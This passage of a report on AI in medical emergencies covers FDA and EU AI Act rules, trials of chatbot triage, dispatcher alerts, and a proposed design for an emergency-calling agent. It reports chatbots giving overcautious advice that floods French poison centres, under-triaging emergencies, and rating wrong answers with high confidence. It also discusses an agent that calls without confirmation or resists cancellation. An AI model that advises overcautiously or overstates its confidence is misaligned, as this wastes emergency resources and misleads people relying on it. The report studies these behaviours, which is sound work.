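The time available also matters. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This policy can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, it can cover a tool that recommends care for chronic back pain, but not one for acute back pain after an injury if the patient may need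 immediate treatment.

The FDA's reason is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A clinician may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The guidance states that this bias gets worse when there is no time to consider other information. That is plausible, but the guidance cites only one conference paper from 2004, which is weak support for such an important boundary.

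Suppose that software gives wrong advice in 20 of every 1,000 cases. A clinician with time to think might catch 80% of the errors and miss 4, while a rushed clinician might catch only 20% and miss 16. A patient who cannot recognise any of the errors would miss all 20. With these numbers, the rushed clinician's misses are much closer to the patient's than to the unhurried clinician's, so it makes sense for the exemption to exclude urgent decisions as well as patients.

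But patients may make worse decisions without the software. If they would have been wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, software that is wrong in 20 would help them considerably. They can still benefit if the software is regulated as a device, because the manufacturer can sell it after meeting the relevant requirements. The FDA does not enforce those requirements for some patient software that it considers low-risk, so a tool can legally be a medical device and still reach patients without prior review.

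### Emergency calls and chatbots

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk under the Act. They include evaluating and classifying emergency calls, and setting priorities for sending ambulances, police or firefighters. Developers of these systems will have to meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

These requirements do not apply yet. Amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the requirements for the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

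Having a trained supervisor does not take an AI system off the EU's high-risk list. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. An emergency centre is therefore still using a high-risk system even if a dispatcher confirms every AI ranking. The US exemption for medical software works almost the opposite way, because a professional's ability to review the advice helps keep a product outside the device rules.

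The Act exempts some systems with narrow or preparatory tasks. Software that only transcribes calls for the record might qualify. But if the transcript goes to a second program that ranks the calls, the Commission would assess the two together. Otherwise a developer could avoid the rules by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts. The Commission takes the same approach to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

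The guidelines are not binding, even in final form. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026 and invited comments until June 23, but there is no formal timetable for adopting it.

The entry on emergency calls mainly protects people whose calls reach a professional, and someone who asks an app whether to call an ambulance may never reach one. The Act also lists systems for emergency patient triage, which could cover some such apps, and an app that counts as a medical device may fall under separate product rules. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because its classification depends on the developer's intended use, and people in a crisis may use it even if it wasn't intended for emergencies.

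Some US states have regulated chatbots more directly. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 followed in January 2026. Both require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. Both laws define companion chatbots by their humanlike, continuing interaction with a user, so they may not cover a tool that answers one urgent question.

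Neither law sets a minimum share of suicidal users that a chatbot must recognise. Starting in July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. That count excludes people the chatbot missed, and a high count could reflect either many users in danger or many false activations. Regulators would learn more from tests on conversations that clinicians had already assessed, which would measure both sensitivity and specificity. They would also need to know how many people contacted the crisis service after a referral, because a chatbot that only displays a phone number relies on the user to call, and a user in crisis may be unable to do so.

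## What happens when untrained people use AI in a crisis

People ask chatbots whether they need a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

An untrained person who uses AI in a crisis has to judge its answer and then act on it, usually without help. Researchers have mostly tested the answers, often using written cases instead of patients, and have rarely followed what people did next.

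### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants received scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. They had to work out what was probably wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the design.

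Some participants consulted one of three large language models, the software behind chatbots: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026).

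| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | About 56% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | About 44% |
| People using other methods | Over 40% | Similar to people using the models |

Accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower for identifying the condition when people consulted the models than when the models worked alone, but only about 12 points lower for choosing the action. In an emergency the action matters more, and the models were poor at choosing it even when given every detail. Participants who passed on everything might still have made the right choice only a little over half the time.

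About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what participants typed, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One person reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the full scenario pointed to gallstones.

Two other participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One described the sudden onset of the "worst headache ever", and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. The other described a terrible headache, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The second user had also mentioned a stiff neck and pain from light, so it would be unfair to blame only them. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, but the user could not know that GPT-4o's advice depended on this detail.

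Participants also had trouble using the AI's answers. They sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis, and they struggled to tell good advice from bad in answers that often mixed the two. Bainbridge assigned this kind of judgment to an experienced operator, but most of these participants had no medical training.

Doctors disagree about how useful chatbots are for medical advice. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco argues that the advice is much better than nothing, and better than a second cousin's. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School finds chatbots useful before or after a doctor's appointment but discourages people from using them to triage emergencies. Wachter is right to compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. But in Bean's study, people in the control group who used a search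 engine did at least as well as those who used a chatbot.

The participants were also acting out written scenarios. Someone in real pain knows where it hurts without being told, but may be too frightened or ill to type much.

### Newer models that ask more questions

The three models in the study were current in late 2024. OpenAI told The New York Times, whose article The Star reprinted, that it had since retired its model and that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The change addresses the right problem, but the figure doesn't show whether people make better decisions afterwards.

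The obvious way to replicate Bean's trial would be to have members of the public use current models, with the same scenarios and a control group. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* does part of this by testing newer models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on whether they ask the key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plan. But it tests the models' behaviour, whereas the largest losses in Bean's trial occurred in the interaction between the models and people.

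*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of having a chatbot question real users. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to a Google chatbot in the Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

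The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate. An answer counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a health professional. Versions that asked the standard questions doctors learn in training were accurate in 77.5% of cases, and versions that chose their own questions were accurate in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The versions differed in their instructions, and the base version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model by the end of the study. Asking questions therefore seems to recover a good deal of what untrained users leave out, even without a better model.

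The result concerns diagnosis rather than urgency. Only 1,228 participants reported a professional's diagnosis, and probably few of the people who described their symptoms to a fitness app were in immediate danger. A long interview could also harm a patient who is having a stroke.

One way to limit that harm is to end the interview once the answers point clearly to an emergency. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each level of urgency instead of writing text. The best model got 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases right, and Bontrup concluded that such models should not replace existing triage software.

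The models were more promising as an early check. Using basic details, the main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best model could decide whether there was an emergency for about half of users, at a 5% error margin. The other half would have to continue with the assessment. Whether 5% is tolerable depends on the type of error, since wrongly ruling out a heart attack is far worse than sending a healthy person to be checked.

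### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. The following month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported how well it judged urgency. The study measured under-triage, in which the advice is less urgent than the patient needs, and over-triage, in which it is more urgent.

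The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood results. Three physicians set the right level of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care and comments from family or friends, which produced 960 responses.

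In cases with only one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), recommending that the patient see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), mostly by recommending a scheduled appointment, and sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

The 51.6% figure is based on two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The table shows how many of the 16 responses to each version under-triaged the case.

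| | Symptoms and history only | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 15 | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 | 5 |

The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Combined with the main test, that makes 33 under-triaged responses out of 192, or 17%. Neither figure estimates the risk to real users, because the researchers didn't choose cases to match how often each emergency occurs. The test does show a weakness with illnesses that are dangerous because of how they may progress.

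In one asthma case, the AI identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing but still advised waiting. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that this kind of contradiction happened often. A doctor could notice it and overrule the advice, but most patients would not know that the carbon dioxide mattered more than the reassurance.

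In borderline cases, the recommendation also changed more often when family or friends played down the symptoms (13.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% otherwise). Nearly all of the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable, but bystanders often play down symptoms in real emergencies.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The test did require a single letter for the level of urgency and did not allow clarifying questions. But Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ordinary users would be unlikely to get better results, because they give less complete information.

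### How much depends on the form of the answer

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested both arguments in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same 60 written cases to six 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. They changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both. The table shows under-triage in the four cases that produced the 51.6% figure.

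| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter for one of four levels | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's own words | A letter for one of four levels | 21% |
| A patient's own words | Free text | 50% |

The headline rate therefore depends heavily on the form of the answer, as OpenAI implied in its objection, but the more natural form produced the worse score. In the last row, every under-triaged answer recommended seeing a doctor that day, advice that two scoring models placed in the 24-to-48-hour level.

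For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The scoring models counted only the main recommendation, not the conditions attached to it. A physician reviewed two of the answers to these emergencies and judged both appropriate and safe.

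When cases were written in a patient's words, about 60% of all the free-text answers made the need for more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. Clinicians often begin this way too, but they are there to hear the reply. An untrained user has to own a meter, read it correctly and remember which reading means they should go to hospital. Someone who reads the answer, feels too ill to look for the meter and goes to bed gets no help, so medically sound advice can still be unsafe automation by the do-nothing test.

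None of the four formats let the conversation continue. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with scripted patient replies, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores the outcome. Some of the disagreement may remain even then, because their reviewing physician did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

Later models have done better on some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk responses from each model, 4 from ChatGPT-5.5 (8%), 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash (16%) and 11 from Grok 4.1 (22%) under-triaged the case. These rates are lower than 51.6%, but the cases were different, so the comparison doesn't measure progress since January. The sample is also small, so ChatGPT-5.5's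 true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

### Responses to suicidal users

ChatGPT Health can display a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only 4. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who had one, although having a method usually means greater danger.

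In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the patient's thoughts and history. When the researchers added normal blood results, it appeared in none. The results had no bearing on the danger, so the trigger seems to respond to the wrong features of a message. The written advice in both versions recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. Without the banner, the patient still received this advice but lost the quickest route to a person.

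*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate the urgency of psychiatric cases and their own confidence. In 23 answers, the chatbots rated an emergency as less urgent than it was, and they rated their confidence as high in all 23. About 96% of all confidence ratings were high, so an untrained user could not use them to spot a mistake.

Each message in that test contained every fact needed to judge the danger. People in a suicidal crisis may hint at it, joke about it or deny it, and a chatbot that responds well to a full description could miss the danger in all of these cases. Neither study followed anyone to see whether they contacted a crisis service.

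### Instructions for first aid

A person giving CPR needs spoken instructions, because both hands are on the patient's chest. In *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* (2023), Murk, Goralnick and colleagues asked voice assistants from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft eight questions about CPR aloud. Only 28% of the responses suggested calling the emergency services. About a third gave CPR instructions, and 12% gave them aloud.

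Those products are now several years old, and current assistants can hold a conversation, so the percentages are probably out of date. The study also assessed only the responses. Good instructions might still lead to poor compressions if the user is kneeling on a soft bed or stops to ask a question.

A fair test would compare an AI assistant with an emergency call, since people who can reach a smart speaker can usually reach a phone. In a Copenhagen trial, dispatchers began giving CPR instructions in about 63% of confirmed cardiac arrests, on average two and a half minutes into the call. An assistant could improve on that if it coached the user while the call was going through. It could also make things worse if talking to it delayed the call.

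The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that researchers are exploring smart speakers, wearable devices and cameras that would detect a cardiac arrest automatically. These could help people who collapse alone, when nobody is there to act on advice.

### Alerts for emergency dispatchers

In the Copenhagen trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), trained dispatchers used AI software that listened to calls and estimated every second whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. The city's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics who receive six weeks of training in handling emergency calls.

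Between September 2018 and December 2019, the researchers randomly split 5,242 of the calls the software flagged into two groups. Dispatchers saw the alert on their screens in one group but not in the other. After exclusions, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests remained. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

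Yet across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Cardiac arrests made up less than 1% of the calls, so more than four in five alerts were false even though the software's specificity was 97.4%. A dispatcher who had learned to distrust the alerts would usually have been right. Dispatchers who saw the alerts still failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests that the software had flagged.

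The software also had little room to improve recognition, because the trial included only cardiac arrests that it had detected, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those without help. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have produced a difference of only 9.5. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

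The alert typically came about 20 seconds before the dispatcher reached the same conclusion. By then, many dispatchers may already have been asking the caller whether the patient was breathing. The same dispatchers also handled calls both with and without alerts, so they could have learned from the alerts and improved on the other calls. The researchers regretted not giving the dispatchers more training on the system.

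Following every alert would have led to 54 more recognised cardiac arrests and 1,519 more ambulances sent (a 2.7% increase), or about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Under the threshold rule for automatic crash calls, following every alert would be worthwhile if missing a cardiac arrest is at least 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance needlessly. It probably is, unless ambulances are so scarce that each false call delays help for someone else.

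Experts can also trust AI too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined 736 decisions by 46 physicians who assess skin problems. The invitation did not disclose that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have.

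The two studies are consistent if people adjust their trust to how often a machine has been right. The skin model was right on about 86% of the questions available for the study, and the Copenhagen alerts were right less than 20% of the time. Trust based on an average does not help when a usually accurate machine is wrong or a usually inaccurate one is right, and in both studies the expert's own judgement mattered in those exceptions.

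### Novices who work with an expert

In a middle arrangement, AI guides a novice through a task and an expert makes the judgement. Ultrasound of the heart normally requires long training, partly because a small movement of the probe can spoil the picture. In *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use* (2021), Narang, Bae and colleagues had eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scan 240 patients, following software instructions on how to move the probe.

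Cardiologists then reviewed the scans. In 98.8% of patients, the images were good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber and to check for fluid around the heart. The guidance let nurses take these images without the usual skill, but cardiologists still interpreted them.

An expert can also spot a blurred image and ask for another, which is a better safeguard than asking the novice whether the scan went well. But nurses are used to handling patients, and these scans were not emergencies. The guidance would be of little use to a bystander who had to wait half an hour for a cardiologist to look at the image.

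Taking a medical history can be split in the same way. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE, a Google chatbot, interviewed patients who had booked urgent-care visits at a clinic. Of the 114 patients who began the process, 100 completed the conversation. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six.

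None of the 98 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. The results are encouraging for a chatbot supervised by a doctor, but without the doctor, nobody would have made those corrections.

### From advice to action

These studies measured different things, and few of them observed people acting in a real emergency.

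| Study | Who used the AI | What the researchers measured | Real emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public | The condition and action they chose for a scenario | No |
| Breda and colleagues | People with their own symptoms | Accuracy of the diagnosis | Not the focus |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Researchers entering written cases | Advice and crisis banners | No |
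| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Researchers entering written cases | Advice | No |
| Murk and colleagues | Researchers asking questions | Instructions | No |
| Blomberg and colleagues | Trained dispatchers | Recognition and the start of CPR instructions | Yes |
| Narang and colleagues | Nurses new to ultrasound | Quality of the images they took | No |

A study by Cotte and colleagues came closer to measuring what patients do, because it examined both the care people intended to seek and the care they received after using an AI symptom checker. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, reports that patients were less uncertain afterwards and made better use of healthcare. These findings are evidence of what patients did, but they concern general care, where a patient can usually reconsider the next day.

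None of these studies tested an AI agent that could act for an untrained person in a real emergency, such as by calling an ambulance. Studies of AI advice are a poor substitute because people don't always follow advice. If a chatbot correctly identifies 90 of 100 emergencies and 70% of those users follow its advice, help reaches 63 people. An agent that placed the calls itself could get help to all 90 if every call got through.

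But an agent that acts for people also removes a check, because they no longer decide whether to follow its advice. If the same system wrongly identified an emergency in 5% of 10,000 ordinary health questions, a chatbot would give 500 people bad advice, which many would ignore, while an agent would make 500 false emergency calls. Both sets of numbers are illustrative. Written cases cannot show how often frightened people follow correct advice or how often they stop a mistaken action, and those are the two numbers that matter most.

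## Specifying an AI agent for untrained people in a crisis

AI agents that act on their users' behalf are already consumer products. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Since December 2, 2026, they have come with a $20-a-month subscription. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes a wallet for purchases that the user approves, and a screen where users can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's tasks. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects a price drop on a recently bought TV and starts a refund request "once you approve".

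These controls require the user to monitor the agent, judge its actions and take over, as a trained supervisor would. That is reasonable for a refund, because users know whether they want their money back and a mistake does little harm. A parent whose child has swallowed pills can't do any of these things. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. The check could do some of the judging for the user, but custom rules help only if someone foresaw the emergency.

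The specification below is inferred from defibrillators, crash calls and autoland, except where it cites a source. It is not a published standard. The closest published model is webPOISONCONTROL, a free online tool from a US poison centre that advises the public on possible poisonings. Litovitz, Benson and Smolinske (2016) evaluated its first year.

### The assumed user and the decisions left to them

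Suppose a father in the United States is alone with his two-year-old daughter at her grandmother's house. He finds her beside an open weekly pill box with several empty compartments. She seems well. He doesn't know what the pills were or how many she ate, so he asks his phone's AI agent, which can place calls, whether small white pills are dangerous.

The developer of an emergency AI agent could design it for the account holder, who has chosen the settings and entered a home address and medical history, or for whoever is holding the phone. Designing for the account holder gives the agent more information, but a babysitter may be using the phone somewhere other than the stored address. The agent should use the stored information when it is available but be able to work without it. Permission to place emergency calls should be on by default, because people often leave default settings unchanged.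 When Hansen and colleagues asked 90 adults to use a defibrillator on a child-sized manikin, only 20 switched it from adult to child mode.

The father should decide only what he can settle by looking.

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is she awake and breathing normally? | The father | He can see her |
| Which number to call | The agent, by a fixed rule | The rule is short and testable in advance |
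| Whether to look for the pill bottles before calling | The developer, in advance | The call can start while he looks |
| Whether the pills are dangerous | A poison specialist | Nobody present knows what they were |
| How to treat her | A poison specialist or clinician | A wrong treatment can do harm |

A fixed rule already exists for which number to call. The Virginia Department of Health's *Poisoning Response* advises calling 911 if the person is drowsy or unconscious, has a seizure, is extremely agitated, has trouble breathing or took a large amount on purpose. If the person is acting normally and has mild symptoms or none, it advises calling Poison Control. The agent can turn this list into questions about what the father sees. It can also warn him not to make the child vomit, a common mistake that KidsHealth's *What to Do About Poisoning* advises against.

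Asking the father whether to call would prevent some needless calls, because he knows his daughter. But he would then have to judge whether this is an emergency, which is what he wanted to find out.

### What starts emergency mode

People rarely activate an emergency mode by mistake during a conversation if it requires a button or a spoken phrase, but the father would have to know about the button or phrase and believe he has an emergency. Automatic recognition would activate the mode when he casually asks about white pills, but also when someone asks about a pill found in a coat pocket or researches a crime novel.

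An agent can have both routes, with the automatic one split into two steps that require different amounts of evidence. Weak evidence is enough to enter emergency mode, because the user only has to answer one question, "Has anyone swallowed them?" Placing a call takes up a specialist's time, so it requires stronger evidence. If the father answers yes or says he isn't sure, the agent calls.

An untrained user's silence is hard to interpret. A user who asks about a pill and then stops replying has probably closed the app. But if the last message was "my daughter ate pills", the user may be holding an unconscious child, and the agent should call emergency services.

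### Operating limits and the safe end state

The pilot version of webPOISONCONTROL accepted only people aged 6 months to 79 years who had swallowed one substance, had no symptoms or serious illness, and were neither pregnant nor suicidal. It used more than 1,200 sets of rules, written by toxicologists for particular ingredients, to recommend staying home, going to an emergency department or calling a poison centre. Many of the thresholds were lower for the public than for poison-centre staff using the same rules, so members of the public were referred to a person sooner in doubtful cases.

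Of 9,256 cases, the tool sent 73.3% home, 24.5% to a poison centre and 2.1% to an emergency department. Among the 2,118 home cases with follow-up, nobody reported a major effect or a death. The rate of such outcomes in home cases is therefore below about 0.14% at 95% confidence, provided that the people who reported back were like the 69% who did not. The researchers worked for or with the organisations behind the tool, but a toxicologist checked all the cases and found that the software had applied its rules correctly in every one.

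The tool now also covers some symptoms, as well as substances that are inhaled or get in the eyes or on the skin, according to webPOISONCONTROL's *Background*. It still excludes exposures to more than one substance. A weekly pill box probably held several medicines, so the father's case is outside the tool's limits, and the agent should call Poison Control instead of estimating the danger. If the father then found that every missing pill was the same children's vitamin, a tool like this could assess the case, but a specialist would already be on the line.

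Wider limits on the agent would spare specialists more calls, but narrower limits would give it fewer chances to make a confident mistake. Litovitz and colleagues started with narrow limits on their tool, and these widened later. That order is sensible for an agent too.

The agent reaches a safe end state when a professional has accepted the case and the father knows what to do next. Showing a phone number on the screen is easier, and by the standard of the Stanford proposal for driverless cars it might be the best a text-only chatbot can do, but the child needs more than that. If Poison Control doesn't answer promptly, or the girl becomes drowsy, the agent should call 911. With no phone signal, the agent has no safe end state, much like autoland without satellites, and should tell the father at once to get help from a neighbour or take her to an emergency department.

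### The handover message

According to the Virginia Department of Health, call handlers will want to know what the person swallowed, how much and how long ago, whether the container is at hand, the person's age, weight and symptoms, and any other medicines and health problems. The agent can collect some of this while the phone rings, but it should not delay the call to complete the list.

It is better for the agent to connect the father to the specialist and send the facts as data than to speak for him, because the specialist can then question him and hear how the child sounds. Crash calls also work this way. Where the centre can't receive data, the agent could open with a short spoken message: "Automated call. The father is on the line. Girl aged two, may have swallowed several kinds of unknown pills, time unknown. He reports that she is awake and breathing normally." It should then stay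 quiet unless someone asks it for something, such as the phone's location.

The words "he reports" matter because the agent has not examined the girl. A message that only called her stable would present a frightened man's glance as a medical finding.

### Tests before release

Forlini reports that OpenAI evaluates its agents with LifeVal, which covers tasks such as booking classes and ordering groceries. A high score on those tasks would be weak evidence of how well an agent would perform in the grandmother's kitchen.

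Written cases take little effort to write and can cover thousands of variations, so they suit testing the rule for choosing which number to call and the recognition of emergencies. They can't show what people do, so a developer also needs trials with parents who have never used emergency mode, in a realistic room with a doll, a pill box and real call handlers on the phone. The parents should think they are testing something else, after giving the same prior consent as participants in a surprise test of an autoland button. Some trials should include a wrong address, no phone signal, or two adults who disagree about what happened.

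The main outcomes should be the share of parents who reach a specialist and how quickly they do so. The comparison group should have an ordinary phone. A parent who knows the number can dial it in seconds, so an agent that spends two minutes asking sympathetic questions could do worse than a refrigerator sticker with the number on it.

### Monitoring after release

In October 2026, Utah began a staged pilot of an AI from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

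The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a 12-month contract that makes the company fully responsible for monitoring. It also prohibits the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. That clause would suit an emergency agent well, because someone helping a choking child has no time to read terms of service.

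An emergency call can't wait for a physician's approval, so in the first stage a trained person employed by the developer could listen live and correct the agent during the call. The patient counts for each stage are also too small to reliably reveal rare mistakes. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake in one case in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10% in the first 100 cases and 39% in the first 500. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but for emergencies such as poisoning, the developer should loosen review only after several thousand cases of each kind, and tighten it again after any major change to the model.

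To find the calls the agent should have made but didn't, the developer would have to follow up people whose questions came close to the threshold, or ask poison centres and hospitals which patients had consulted the agent first. Reviewing the calls it did make won't uncover them. webPOISONCONTROL sends follow-up emails to users who give an address, at intervals suited to the substance, and changes its advice if worrying symptoms appear. In the pilot, it did so in 26 of the 2,118 cases with follow-up.

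### Acting without confirmation

The agent could ask permission to call Poison Control, announce the call and place it, or call without telling anyone. Asking protects against false calls but adds a decision for someone who is already struggling. A secret call would be a breach of trust, and the father might hang up in confusion. Announcing the call works best here. The agent can say, "I'm calling Poison Control. Say stop if nobody swallowed anything." The father can then cancel while the phone rings, without delaying the call.

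An agent should act without confirmation when waiting could do serious harm and a mistaken action would do little harm, or when a person can easily undo the action. A phone call to a professional usually qualifies under the threshold rule for crash calls, but giving medicine never does. OpenAI's *operator system card*, which describes the safeguards on an earlier agent called Operator, lists confirmation prompts before critical actions and refusal of high-risk tasks. These are good defaults for shopping, but in an emergency, a prompt that nobody answers stops the agent from acting, just as a refusal would.

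The father should be able to cancel before the call connects. Once it connects, he can tell the specialist it was a mistake, and the specialist closes the case. This avoids a silent hang-up that the centre might have to investigate.

Cancelling the call should be harder if he has already reported that the girl is unconscious. He may have 911 on another phone, or she may have woken up, but he may also be afraid of being blamed. The agent could ask, "Is she awake now?", and keep the call going unless he says yes or says that help is on the way. Some people will find this intrusive, and overriding a conscious adult is a serious step, so a developer should limit it to cases where someone else's life is in danger.

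### Many automated calls at once

French poison centres have already had a surge of calls that their staff attribute to AI, although the callers were people rather than AI agents. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, says callers asked questions such as whether it is safe to eat a yogurt a day past its date or a salad that had a slug in it.

Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются* that calls to the Marseille centre have doubled since July 2026, to about 200 a day. In July and August, calls rose by 51% in Bordeaux, 33% in Lyon and 22% in Toulouse. Staff in Paris report that at least half of callers had consulted Google or ChatGPT first. Nobody has counted how many would have called anyway, but some callers apologise and say the AI's warning frightened them.

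Much of the trouble comes from AI systems that are too cautious and recommend a call at the slightest uncertainty. The poison centres have asked developers to improve the systems' medical advice and asked the health ministry for another €2 million a year. They don't want to discourage callers because they might miss a real poisoning.

An agent that dials by itself could make this much worse. If a million households used one and each had one harmless scare a year, calling every time would produce about 2,740 calls a day, nearly 14 times Marseille's current volume. If the agent first applied rules like webPOISONCONTROL's and called in 24.5% of cases, it would place about 670 a day. The agent therefore needs to be able to tell people that they can stay home. In a white paper, webPOISONCONTROL (2020) put the cost of managing a poisoning online at a third of the cost by phone, though that is the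 operator's own figure.

For the calls that remain, the agent could identify itself as automated and send the case record ahead, as webPOISONCONTROL does when it makes a case available to the local poison centre. Two phones reporting the same emergency from one house should produce only one call. Developers could also pay for staff to screen doubtful calls, as some carmakers do for crash calls. Screening can cause delays, so reports of an unconscious child should skip it.

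Agents also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so a faulty update could make thousands of them call emergency services within an hour, whereas worried parents would never all call at once. Developers should agree with emergency services in advance on how to handle a jump in calls. Sending the calls to human screeners would be safer than switching off emergency mode for everyone.

### A small firm under a ransomware attack

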